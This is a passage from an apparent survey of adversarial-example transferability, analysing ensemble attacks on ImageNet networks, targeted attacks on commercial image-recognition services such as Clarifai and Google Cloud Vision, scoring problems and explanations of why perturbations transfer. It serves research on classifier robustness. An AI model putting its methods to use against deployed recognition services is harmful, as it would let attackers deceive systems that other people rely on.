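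Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits worked best in practice, although this arithmetic suggests averaging losses for a targeted attack. They used four ImageNet networks, three from the Inception family and one ResNet-152, and 1,000 photographs that their networks all classified correctly. They held out each network in turn and attacked the other three with equal weights and a budget of 16. The attacks were the one-step fast gradient sign method, a ten-step version, and a ten-step version with momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward into each step. The table gives the share of images that the held-out network misclassified, averaged over the four networks.

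| Attack | Probabilities | Logits | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 37.4% | 40.1% | 36.9% |
| Ten steps | 50.8% | 57.8% | 49.8% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 75.4% | 78.8% | 72.6% |

Averaging logits did best in all twelve held-out comparisons, beating averaging probabilities by 1.3 to 9.4 percentage points. On the networks inside the ensemble, averaging probabilities did slightly better in both ten-step attacks when ResNet-152 was held out (99.9% against 99.6%, and 99.8% against 99.6%). These gaps are too small to matter, but they mean that Dong and colleagues are not quite right to claim that averaging logits also did best inside the ensemble.

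The more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only untargeted attacks. Dong and colleagues' untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct label y. When the attacker averages probabilities, each network's weight is its share of the probability remaining on y, so a network that still gives the right answer gets the most weight. If three networks give y a probability of 0.01 and the fourth gives it 0.97, the fourth gets 97% of the weight. Averaging losses gives it only 25%, and its gradient is tiny because it is confident, so most of the combined gradient comes from the three networks that the image already fools. That may be why averaging losses came last in eleven of the twelve comparisons. In a targeted attack, averaging probabilities favours the networks already fooled and averaging losses favours the others, so the ranking may not carry over.

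*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports the same ranking for untargeted attacks, with logits ahead of probabilities and probabilities ahead of losses. Its surrogates were ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet, and its victims were two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Attacking the surrogates in parallel succeeded 82.3% of the time with logits, 73.5% with probabilities and 72.4% with losses. Attacking them one after another succeeded 85.2% of the time.

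The paper's explanation is less convincing than its measurements. It derives a gradient for averaged probabilities that contains the factor p(1 − p), which is below 1, and concludes that this gradient is weaker than the one from averaged logits. A direct derivation also divides by the mean probability, which can make the gradient larger when that probability is very small. Moreover, the attack in this experiment uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient at each pixel, so a uniformly weaker gradient would produce exactly the same steps, although the relative weight of the networks does affect the image.

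Later papers describe the 2016 method inconsistently. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) credits Liu and colleagues with averaging predicted probabilities. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) does the same in one passage but credits them with averaging logits in another. The 2016 paper's written objective does average probabilities, but the summed Adam updates probably behave more like averaged losses, with each network's gradient rescaled to a common size. Logit averaging is still used, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) adopts it for its "simplicity and effectiveness".

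### Targeted results with one network held out

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five networks, 100 photographs and target labels as before. They held out one network at a time, made a targeted image from each photograph against the other four, and counted how often the held-out network gave the target label. The images had an average RMSD of 29.7 to 31.1, higher than in the main single-surrogate tests. For a fair comparison, the table shows the best result that any single surrogate achieved against each held-out network at an RMSD of about 31.

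| Held-out network | Matching rate, four surrogates | Matching rate, best single surrogate | Top-5 rate, four surrogates | Top-5 rate, best single surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 5% | 87% | 10% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 2% | 88% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 2% | 86% | 6% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 2% | 51% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 1% | 32% | 4% |

The average matching rate was 32%, compared with 1.5% across all the single-surrogate pairs at the same distortion, so distortion can't explain the gain. Chance can't either, because even for GoogLeNet, the weakest case, 11 successes in 100 give a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 19%. The ensemble attack used four times as many gradient computations, since each of its 100 steps went through four networks. Liu and colleagues did not give the single-surrogate attack extra steps to match, but its loss had already levelled off.

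The target label was among the held-out ResNet's five highest-scoring labels for 86% to 88% of the images but came first for only 38% to 46%. So for about half of the images, the attack raised the target label from far down the ranking into the top five but not to first place. On GoogLeNet, the target label was not in the top five for 68% of the images.

The attack also sometimes failed on the surrogates themselves. Single-surrogate attacks had almost always produced the target label on their own network, but with four surrogates the average success rate on the networks in the ensemble was 81%. VGG-16 gave the target label for 97% to 99% of the images, the ResNets for 68% to 90%, and GoogLeNet for 63% to 77%.

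Liu and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which does not directly supervise any individual network. That agrees with the gradient derived above, where a network that the image already fools gets most of the weight. VGG-16 does not appear to be that network, because removing it did not help the others. With VGG-16 held out, GoogLeNet gave the target label for 63% of the images, lower than in any other ensemble, and the ResNets did so for 68% to 78%. The target label was among the top five for 99% to 100% of the images on every network inside the ensemble, so the attack still affected all of them.

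Both observations make sense if the separate Adam updates had largely evened out the weights. The large steps may then account for some of the failures. An image that moves 16 levels at a time, with updates from four networks, can easily finish just on the wrong side of one network's boundary. Liu and colleagues did not test a smaller learning rate for the ensemble, so this remains a guess.

Success on the networks in an ensemble did not predict success on the held-out network. The ensemble used to attack GoogLeNet had the highest average success rate on its own four networks, 90%, and the lowest on GoogLeNet.

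In the supplement to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong and colleagues report a similar targeted test with four normally trained networks and three adversarially trained ones, whose training data included adversarial images. Each attack used six networks as surrogates and held out the seventh, with a budget of 48, three times the usual limit. Against the ensemble itself, the momentum attack reached the target label on at least 99.5% of images. Against held-out networks with normal training, it succeeded 11.4% to 17.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% without momentum. Against held-out adversarially trained networks, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. When they limited the L2 distance instead, to an RMSD of 48, the momentum attack succeeded 17.4% to 21.8% of the time on held-out normally trained networks and at most 2.0% on adversarially trained ones.

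Those rates are mostly lower than the ones Liu and colleagues found, even though Dong and colleagues used two more surrogates and allowed more distortion. The experiments differ in too many ways to single out one cause. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps, compared with 100 for Liu and colleagues, and whenever they held out a normally trained network, half of their surrogates were adversarially trained.

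### Untargeted and one-step attacks on an ensemble

Untargeted images transferred almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues made them with the same procedure, using the untargeted objective. The images had an RMSD of about 17, less than the 23 of the single-surrogate images but slightly more than a budget of 16 allows. The networks in the ensemble misclassified every image. The table shows the percentage of images that the held-out network still classified correctly, so lower is better for the attacker.

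| Held-out network | Four surrogates, 100 steps, RMSD about 17 | Best single surrogate, 100 steps, RMSD about 23 | Four surrogates, one step, RMSD about 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| ResNet-101 | 1% | 13% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 17% | 19% |
| VGG-16 | 6% | 19% | 23% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% | 5% | 19% |

In Liu and colleagues' results, images made on VGG-16 alone reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 5%, and images made on ResNet-152 alone reduced it to 11%. This contradicts their statement that no single-surrogate attack had brought accuracy below 12%. The ensemble only matched the best single surrogate on GoogLeNet, though with smaller changes to the image. It did much better than the best single surrogate on the other four networks.

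The correct label was still among the held-out network's top five predictions for 11% to 20% of the untargeted images. The share was higher with nearly every surrogate used alone.

One-step attacks gained much less from the ensemble. The last column gives the results for the fast gradient method, and the sign version gave similar figures, between 20% and 26%. Even the networks inside the ensemble classified up to 18% of the one-step images correctly.

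Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because different networks' gradients are nearly orthogonal to one another, so the ensemble's gradient is nearly orthogonal to each network's own. The second claim holds for a network only if another network's gradient is much larger and dominates the sum. If four gradients are orthogonal and equally long, their sum makes an angle of 60° with each, so a step along it makes half as much progress on every network as an equally long step along that network's own gradient. The weighting in the objective makes it quite possible for one gradient to dominate, because a single step gives no opportunity to correct the imbalance.

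Targeted one-step attacks almost always failed. At an RMSD of about 31, each network, whether in the ensemble or held out, gave the target label to at most 1% of images and ranked it in the top five for at most 3%. In Dong and colleagues' tests with six surrogates, the one-step attack succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, even on the surrogates. Adding surrogates changes the direction of the step, but the image still moves along a single line.

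### Three ResNets among five networks

The held-out ResNets gave the target label 42% of the time on average, compared with 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. When Liu and colleagues held out a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, whereas VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relatives among the surrogates. An attacker who does not know the victim's design is less likely to have such a relative, so the ResNet rates of 38% to 46% probably overstate what the method achieves against an unfamiliar network.

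The two lower rates could also mean that VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are harder to steer towards a chosen label. This seems unlikely for VGG-16, which gave the target label more reliably than any other network when it was a surrogate. It is less clear for GoogLeNet, which was the least successful member, or close to it, of every ensemble that included VGG-16 and two ResNets, but was also the network that untargeted images fooled most easily.

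Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of several networks and found them closer when the architectures were more similar, which is independent evidence that it matters whether the surrogates include relatives of the target. The targeted results from Dong and colleagues are consistent with this. Among their four normally trained networks, the success rate under the budget of 48 was highest against Inception v3 (17.6%) and lowest against ResNet-152 (11.4%). The surrogates for Inception v3 included two adversarially trained versions of the same architecture, while those for ResNet-152 included no other version of it.

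Images optimised against a single ResNet reached the target label on another ResNet at most 5% of the time, so a related surrogate alone is not enough. An ensemble of four surrogates, two of them ResNets, raised that to around 40%. The improvement could have come from the second ResNet, the two unrelated networks or simply the number of surrogates. Liu and colleagues did not report results for an ensemble of only ResNets or one without any, which would have separated these possibilities.

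The related ResNets also distort the results for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, but in the opposite direction. When either network was held out, three of the four surrogates were ResNets, so equal weights gave that one design three quarters of the total. Chen and colleagues argue that equal weighting can let one network's contribution smooth out another's, and they adjust the weights during the attack. Four unrelated surrogates might have done better than 24% against VGG-16 and 11% against GoogLeNet.

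*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) uses a cleaner design, taken from Zhao and colleagues. Its pool is ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3, so each held-out network differs in architecture from all three surrogates. With equal weights, the ordinary cross-entropy loss transferred target labels poorly here, and changing the loss improved the results considerably. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) returned to a pool of five networks, with four as surrogates, and averaged the surrogates' logits. Its attack, much stronger than the one from 2016, reached the target label on the held-out network about 57% of the time on average. That pool again contains two relatives, ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, so the average mixes held-out networks that had a close relative among the surrogates with others that had none.

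## The test on Clarifai and later tests of image-recognition services

The five ImageNet networks were all trained on the same photographs with the same thousand labels. An attacker outside the laboratory rarely has surrogates that share the target's data and labels, so Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a company that sells image classification online. They did not know what kind of model Clarifai used or what data it was trained on, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They built the attack without querying Clarifai, whereas Papernot and colleagues had trained surrogates on a service's outputs.

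### 400 adversarial images for an unknown model

Liu and colleagues first submitted the 100 original photographs to Clarifai and judged all of its labels correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images they had already tried on the ImageNet networks. They had made 200 of these on VGG-16 and 200 on the ensemble without ResNet-152, with 100 targeted and 100 untargeted images in each set. For the untargeted images, they report only that most transferred. The table gives the targeted results, with exact 95% intervals for 100 images.

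| Surrogates | Average RMSD | Labels irrelevant to the true content | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 23.6 | 57% (46.7% to 66.9%) | 2% (0.2% to 7.0%) |
| Four networks, without ResNet-152 | 30.7 | 76% (66.4% to 84.0%) | 18% (11.0% to 26.9%) |

In the VGG-16 results, more than half of the targeted images caused some error, but hardly any of those errors resembled the label the attackers wanted. The tests on the ImageNet networks did not include the rate of errors of any kind for targeted images.

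The ensemble raised the targeted rate to 18%, about half of the 38% that the same images reached on the held-out ResNet-152. Some drop was to be expected, since two of the surrogates were closely related to ResNet-152 and possibly none were closely related to Clarifai's model.

### What Clarifai returned

Clarifai describes an image with several tags, so Liu and colleagues had to judge whether the tags were close enough to the target label. One photograph showed a rose hip, the fruit of a rose, and its target was "stupa", a dome-shaped Buddhist shrine. Clarifai tagged the original "fruit, fall, food, little, wildlife" and the adversarial version "Buddha, gold, temple, celebration, artistic". The new tags don't include "stupa", but they describe a shrine better than a rose hip. For an adversarial image of a pug with the target "sea lion", Clarifai returned "sea seal, ocean, head, sea, cute".

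Other examples are harder to judge. For a viaduct with the target "window screen", Clarifai returned "window, wall, old, decoration, design", which is a match only if a window is close enough to a window screen. For a French bulldog with the target "kite", which in ImageNet means the bird of prey, it returned "feather" and "wing" but also "pet". For a zebra with the target "apiary", it returned "wood, people, outdoors, nature", which fits neither the zebra nor the apiary.

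Liu and colleagues print 18 such examples without marking which ones they counted as successes. None of the 18 has the target label among its printed tags, so all would count as failures under an exact-match rule. Most would count as successes under a rule that accepted any broader category, such as "bird" for a jacamar or "insect" for a ground beetle.

Liu and colleagues sorted each image's tags first by how rarely they appeared across all the results and then by confidence, and printed the top five. The printed tags are therefore not necessarily the ones Clarifai was most confident in. Rare tags tend to be specific, so this order favors specific tags, and Clarifai could still have returned a common tag such as "dog" below the top five.

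### How much of the result is the ensemble's doing

Loose scoring can't account for the gap between 2% and 18%, because Liu and colleagues scored both sets by the same subjective standard, and both sets used the same photographs and target labels. They do not say whether the judges knew which set an image came from, and knowing this could have swayed borderline cases. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. An exact paired test gives a probability of about 0.0004 for so large a difference, even in the least favourable case, where no photograph succeeded in both sets.

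The ensemble images were also more distorted. This probably made little difference to the targeted rate, because larger changes had not helped target labels transfer between the ImageNet networks. It could have contributed more to the rise in irrelevant labels from 57% to 76%. Gaussian noise made the five networks misclassify 21% to 45% of the photographs at an RMSD of 28, and 26% to 55% at an RMSD of 32. Liu and colleagues did not send noisy photographs to Clarifai, so an unknown share of the errors there may have come from the size of the distortion alone.

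### Google Cloud Vision under a budget of 16

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Google's image-recognition service, Cloud Vision, with much less distortion. They started from 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly and optimised each one for 300 steps against four surrogates together (a ResNet, a DenseNet, a VGG and an Inception network), within a distortion budget of 16.

Google returns at most ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%, and the confidences do not add up to 100%. Zhao and colleagues counted a targeted success if the target label appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted success if the correct label was missing from it. They treated labels with similar meanings as the same. They compared cross-entropy loss with Po+Trip, a loss proposed earlier for targeted attacks, and with the target label's logit alone.

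| Loss | Target label in the list | Correct label missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Po+Trip | 8% | 44% |
| Target logit | 18% | 51% |

With 100 images, the 95% interval is 2.9% to 13.9% for cross-entropy and 11.0% to 26.9% for the logit loss. The evidence that the logit loss does better is therefore weaker here than in Zhao and colleagues' laboratory tests, which used 1,000 images.

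The best targeted rate equals the one on Clarifai. Zhao and colleagues reached it with an RMSD of at most 16, or at most 27% of the squared distortion in the Clarifai test. But the services and the scoring differ too much to say which attack was stronger. Google was harder to fool than a laboratory network. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the same logit loss made DenseNet-121 output the target label 72.5% of the time.

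### Four commercial platforms

Both tests used 100 photographs and one service. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, and those of Baidu and Alibaba. They took 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet labels and made adversarial versions in 180 settings, which combined different surrogates, training data and nine attack methods, for a total of 36,000 images. The perturbation limit was 0.1 of the pixel range, or 25.5 levels out of 255, and they concede that some noise is visible at that level.

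They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the service returned no label equivalent to the correct one with confidence above a threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two. The matching rate was the share of images for which the service returned a label equivalent to the surrogate's. The table gives the averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present |
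|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks can succeed on real services, whereas Liu and colleagues found that target labels almost never transfer. Mao and colleagues' numbers do not really support their conclusion. Most of the nine methods do not aim for a particular label, so their matching rate measures how often the service makes the same mistake as the surrogate, rather than whether an attacker can choose the error.

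One targeted method repeatedly steps towards the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. Using regression, Mao and colleagues estimate that its matching rate with ResNets trained from scratch on ordinary images is about 6% on Google and Alibaba and about zero on Amazon and Baidu. Their surrogates had only ten labels, which makes a chance match far more likely than with a thousand. They attacked one surrogate at a time, so they did not test the ensemble method.

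### Where the platforms disagreed with the laboratory

Mao and colleagues' results on surrogates are more informative, and several contradict earlier laboratory work:

- **Depth.** Earlier work had recommended simple surrogates. On the object photographs, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 performed about equally well against the services, while VGG-16 caused 7.8 percentage points more errors than VGG-11, and VGG-13 and VGG-19 were no better than VGG-11. The disagreement is partly one of definition, because the earlier work measured complexity by how much the loss varies and Mao and colleagues measured it by depth.
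- **Architecture.** A laboratory study of 18 networks had found that images made on VGG networks transferred widely and that others seldom transferred outside their own family. Against the four services, no family was consistently best among Inception v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-18.
- **Accuracy.** Surrogates pretrained on the whole of ImageNet were about 5% more accurate than those trained from scratch. They caused 1.8 points fewer errors on the services but raised the matching rate by 2 points. A single notion of similarity between surrogate and victim can't easily explain both changes.
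- **Confidence.** In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, a larger logit margin κ had steadily improved transfer. On the services, it often did not, and in one case raising κ from 60 to 200 brought no gain on Amazon. Success instead followed the gap between the softmax probabilities. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant changes κ but not its answers, which may be why κ is a poor guide across networks.

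One-step attacks also caused more errors than iterative ones. This fits the laboratory study of 18 networks, but much of the difference may come from the size of the changes to the images. The error rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 distance between the original and altered images, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel. One-step sign attacks produce large L2 distances because they change nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed.

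To test this, Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, and kept drawing new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. The method uses no gradients, yet the services missed the correct label on 39.1% of the images at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 25.4% at Alibaba and 16.5% at Amazon. The RMSD is close to 25 levels, which is between the RMSDs of the two sets of targeted images that Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai. This makes it more likely that some of the 57% and 76% came from distortion alone, though random patterns are unlikely to have produced "Buddha" and "temple".

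### Scoring when the label sets differ

Mao and colleagues note that such attacks are hard to score because a service's labels may be broader or narrower than ImageNet's, and it may return several at once. For each ImageNet label, they reviewed everything a service returned for the original photographs and listed the answers they considered equivalent. Leaving out acceptable answers makes the measured matching rate too low and the error rate too high, while including answers that are too broad, such as "sports" for a baseball, has the opposite effect. They argue that this did little harm because their matching rates were low.

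When a service returns several labels, an image can match the surrogate's wrong label and still keep its correct one. On Alibaba's service, the matching rate was 9.7%, but the correct label was missing from only 6.4% of the images, so at least a third of the matched images must have kept it. Zhao and colleagues' rule for targeted success allows the same overlap. An attacker who needs to remove the label "dog" has not succeeded if the service returns both "dog" and "sea lion".

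Accepting broader labels as matches can raise an attack's success rate considerably. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) tested two attacks on Google with five target labels, and accepted "Dog" for "bulldog" and "Signage" for "street sign". Both attacks had their highest success rates on those two labels, with 25% and 26% for the older attack and 61% and 47% for the newer one. For "parachute", where only "Parachute" counted, the older attack succeeded 4% of the time and the newer one 23%. More than a hundred of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds, so an unaltered photograph of a beagle would pass the bulldog test.

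*StyLess* (2023) drops the target label because Google does not support all of ImageNet's categories. It counts any change in Google's top label as a success, and reports success rates of 85.2% for its method and 75.6% for the baseline on 1,000 images made on ResNet-50. This is easier to achieve than a specific target label, and a change from one correct label to another, such as from "Dog" to "Companion dog", would also count.

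*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* instead starts from the victim's label. It builds a table relating the victim's labels to the surrogate's, then attacks the surrogate towards a related label from the surrogate's set. Targeted attacks could succeed this way even when the two sets had no label in common. Scoring doesn't require a list of equivalent labels because the target is one of the victim's own.

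### Newer tests on services that return labels

Reported success on Google Cloud Vision has risen a great deal since 2021. The 2022 tests include those in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* and *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*. *S⁴ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test, using an attack that rescales the image at random during optimisation. The table shows each paper's range of targeted success, from its weakest to its strongest attack or set-up.

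| Test on Google Cloud Vision | Images | Surrogates | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 | four networks | 7% to 18% |
| *Diversified Weight Pruning* | 100 | four networks | 27% to 50% |
| *Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* | 500 | ResNet-50 | 46% to 68% |
| Liu, Peng and colleagues | 500 | ResNet-50, then an ensemble | 39% to 86% |

The attacks improved, but the table can't show by how much, because all four tests accepted similar labels without a shared rule for what counted as similar. The weaker attack in the reverse-perturbation study reached 46% with a single surrogate, two and a half times Zhao and colleagues' best result with four, but part of that difference could come from a more generous list of accepted labels. Google may also have changed its model between the tests. Despite the improvement, *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found the service much harder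 to transfer to than laboratory networks.

Liu, Peng and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure and Baidu, using 100 images for each of five target labels and a perturbation budget of 16. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, their own attack had a targeted success rate of 55% on Google, 67% on Azure and 87% on Baidu. With an ensemble, the rates were 86%, 93% and 96%. In these tests, the ensemble helped even when the single-surrogate attack was strong, and the gain was largest where that attack was weakest.

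The researchers published their lists of accepted answers, which makes the scoring easier to check than in most of these studies. The lists differ between services, and so do the results for the same label. Images from a competing attack that targeted "street sign" succeeded 2% of the time on Google, 39% on Azure and 79% on Baidu. Differences between the models and between the lists could both have contributed.

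Liu, Peng and colleagues also ran a control that the Clarifai test lacked. They sent unaltered photographs to Baidu and scored them by the same rules, and none counted as a success. But the accepted answer for "hippopotamus" on Baidu was the Chinese word for the animal, while the accepted answers on Google included "snout". Google might well label an ordinary photograph of a dog or a pig "snout", so the Baidu control does not show how many of the hippopotamus successes on Google were due to the attack.

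## 2017–2021: what separately trained networks have in common

An explanation of these results must cover why an image that fools one network often fools another, why the attacker's chosen label rarely carries over, and why optimising against several networks helps. Liu and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation by comparing the gradients of their five ImageNet networks and mapping the labels that each network gives to images around one photograph. Later researchers, mostly working with smaller datasets, asked what in the training data could make separately trained networks similar.

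### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation is that networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a step along one network's gradient should also be a step along another's. Liu and colleagues tested this by computing the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients for the same photograph. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The table gives the averages over all photographs.

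| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

They concluded that the gradients are almost orthogonal and that the linear account fails on ImageNet.

The cosines are small but larger than chance would produce. An input to these networks has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. The measured values are four to fifteen times larger. This comparison assumes that gradients are equally likely to point in any direction, but real gradients probably point in some directions more often, such as changes to the pixels of the main object. If they varied in only 1,000 independent directions, a typical chance cosine would be about 0.03. But chance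 cosines are negative as often as positive, so their average over 100 photographs would still typically fall within 0.003 of zero. All ten measured averages are positive, and most are well above 0.003.

A small overlap between two networks' gradients can still matter when the change to the image is large. A single step along VGG-16's gradient at an RMSD of 23.7, with a cosine of 0.02, moves the image along another network's gradient by the equivalent of an RMSD of about 0.5. Optimised images with an RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6 had always fooled the network they were made on, so this movement is perhaps a third of what would be needed to fool a linear network. The other networks classified only 7% to 20% of these one-step images correctly. The cosines also don't predict which pairs of networks have the best transfer. One-step images made on ResNet-152 reduced ResNet-101 to 13% accuracy and GoogLeNet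 to 12%, although the cosine is 0.04 for ResNet-101 and 0.01 for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet's sensitivity to noise may explain some of this.

The same arithmetic applies to an ensemble. If k gradients have equal length and every pair has cosine c, their mean has a cosine of √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k) with each of them. For four orthogonal gradients this is 0.5, the 60° angle derived earlier. The mean also has a cosine of c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c) with the gradient of a network outside the ensemble, which is nearly 2c for four surrogates when c is small. This cosine is larger than c because averaging partly cancels the components peculiar to each surrogate and preserves the component they share.

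The next table shows what this gives for the measured cosines, assuming gradients of equal length, alongside the targeted matching rates from the ensemble attack.

| Held-out network | Highest cosine with one surrogate | Cosine with the mean of four surrogates | Matching rate, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 46% |
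| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 0.02 | 11% |

GoogLeNet's gradient is the least aligned with the others, and GoogLeNet was also the hardest network to steer towards a target label. This is only weak evidence that alignment matters, because there are just five networks and the cosines are rounded to two decimals. For the ResNets, the mean gradient is barely better aligned than the best single surrogate's, yet the matching rate rose from at most 5% to around 40%. The gradient at the original photograph therefore can't explain the whole gain. The attack recomputes its gradients 100 times, and a small advantage at each step may accumulate.

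### Maps of the label regions

To see where the networks agree, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction orthogonal to it. They plotted the results on a plane, where each point is the photograph plus some amount of each direction, and coloured each point by the label a network gave it.

On all five networks, the correct label occupies a region in the middle of the plane, with nearly the same borders on each. An image that has left the region on one network has therefore usually left it on the others, which is what untargeted transfer requires. The wrong labels outside the region match less well. Along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first switch to "orange", but further from the photograph even the ResNets give different labels from one another.

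The plane also contains few labels. ResNet-50 gives 9 labels across it, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 give 10 each, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet give 21 each. For each network, at least 979 of the 1,000 labels never appear, and no choice of step sizes along these two directions would reach them. This supports the earlier explanation for the failure of one-step targeted attacks.

Two details of the map don't fit a simple linear picture. Moving the image backwards along VGG-16's gradient should make the correct label more probable, but the image leaves the correct region much sooner that way than along the random direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the image moves. VGG-16 also has a small hole inside its correct region that the other networks lack. A slight change can move the image into that hole, where it fools only VGG-16. This is consistent with the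 finding that images with an RMSD below 2 rarely transferred. The networks' borders coincide at the scale of the large changes but not at that of the smallest change that fools one network.

The second plane, for targeted attacks, passes through the same photograph and an image optimised against every network except ResNet-101. The four surrogates' regions for the target label align well. ResNet-101's region has nearly the same centre but is much smaller, so an image near the centre of the surrogates' regions would fall inside it, but one near their edge would not.

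This suggests that an ensemble helps by pushing the image towards the middle of the region that the surrogates share. However, the evidence is one plane through one photograph, and ResNet-101 gave the target label for only 43% of the images from this ensemble. For many other images, ResNet-101's region for the target label may be elsewhere or absent.

### Directions that fool two networks

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions fool a network and how many of those also fool a second one. They looked for orthogonal changes that each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. There can be at most 1/α² such changes, because the squared cosines of orthogonal directions with any one vector add up to at most 1. For example, four orthogonal surrogate gradients that each have a cosine of 0.5 with their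 mean reach this limit. A larger budget lets the attacker accept a smaller α and so find more directions, although the paper's informal summary reverses this relationship.

They tested two fully connected networks on MNIST, with changes of L2 length 5 on the 0–1 scale, an RMSD of about 46 levels out of 255. On average, 44 orthogonal directions fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the first and only 2 of these also fooled the second.

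Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance from an image to each network's decision boundary. Along the attack direction, the average distance was 1.64 for one MNIST network, and the boundary of a second network of the same kind was only 0.32 from the first. An image moved about 20% further than needed to cross the first boundary will therefore tend to cross both. This would explain why raising the confidence margin improved transfer in Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, which was still too small to stop attacks of length 5. The boundaries of the ImageNet networks must be further apart relative to their distance from the image, since images that barely fooled one network rarely fooled another.

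Transfer also depends on how the attacker searches. Changes found by a method that stayed inside the network's linear region around each image transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method.

Some of the shared directions come from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues trained models to distinguish 3s from 7s, then shifted every image along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, a direction they computed without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

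They also built a case in which adversarial images don't transfer. They altered two central pixels so that the pair had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can use it to classify perfectly. Before the alteration, more than 60% of adversarial images transferred between the two models. Afterward, small changes still fooled each model, but the changes were different, and an attacker had to combine them to fool both. Networks that learn different patterns from the same images can therefore be equally fragile without sharing any weaknesses.

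All of these tests counted any wrong answer as a success. They show why errors transfer on small datasets, but they don't directly test whether an attacker's chosen label transfers.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the shared weaknesses are patterns in the data that really do predict the label. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

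E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can reverse it with a change to the image too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so networks learn both robust and non-robust features. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, and changing an image to reverse those features will then fool both.

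The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain information about the target label. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target label t, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network output t, and relabelled it t. To a person, nearly every image in the new training set has the wrong label. They trained a network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

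In one version they drew t at random. In the other, t was always the next class in the list, so every dog, for example, had the label of the class after dogs. A network that learned from the visible content of this second set would mislabel ordinary dogs every time. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet with labels merged into nine groups.

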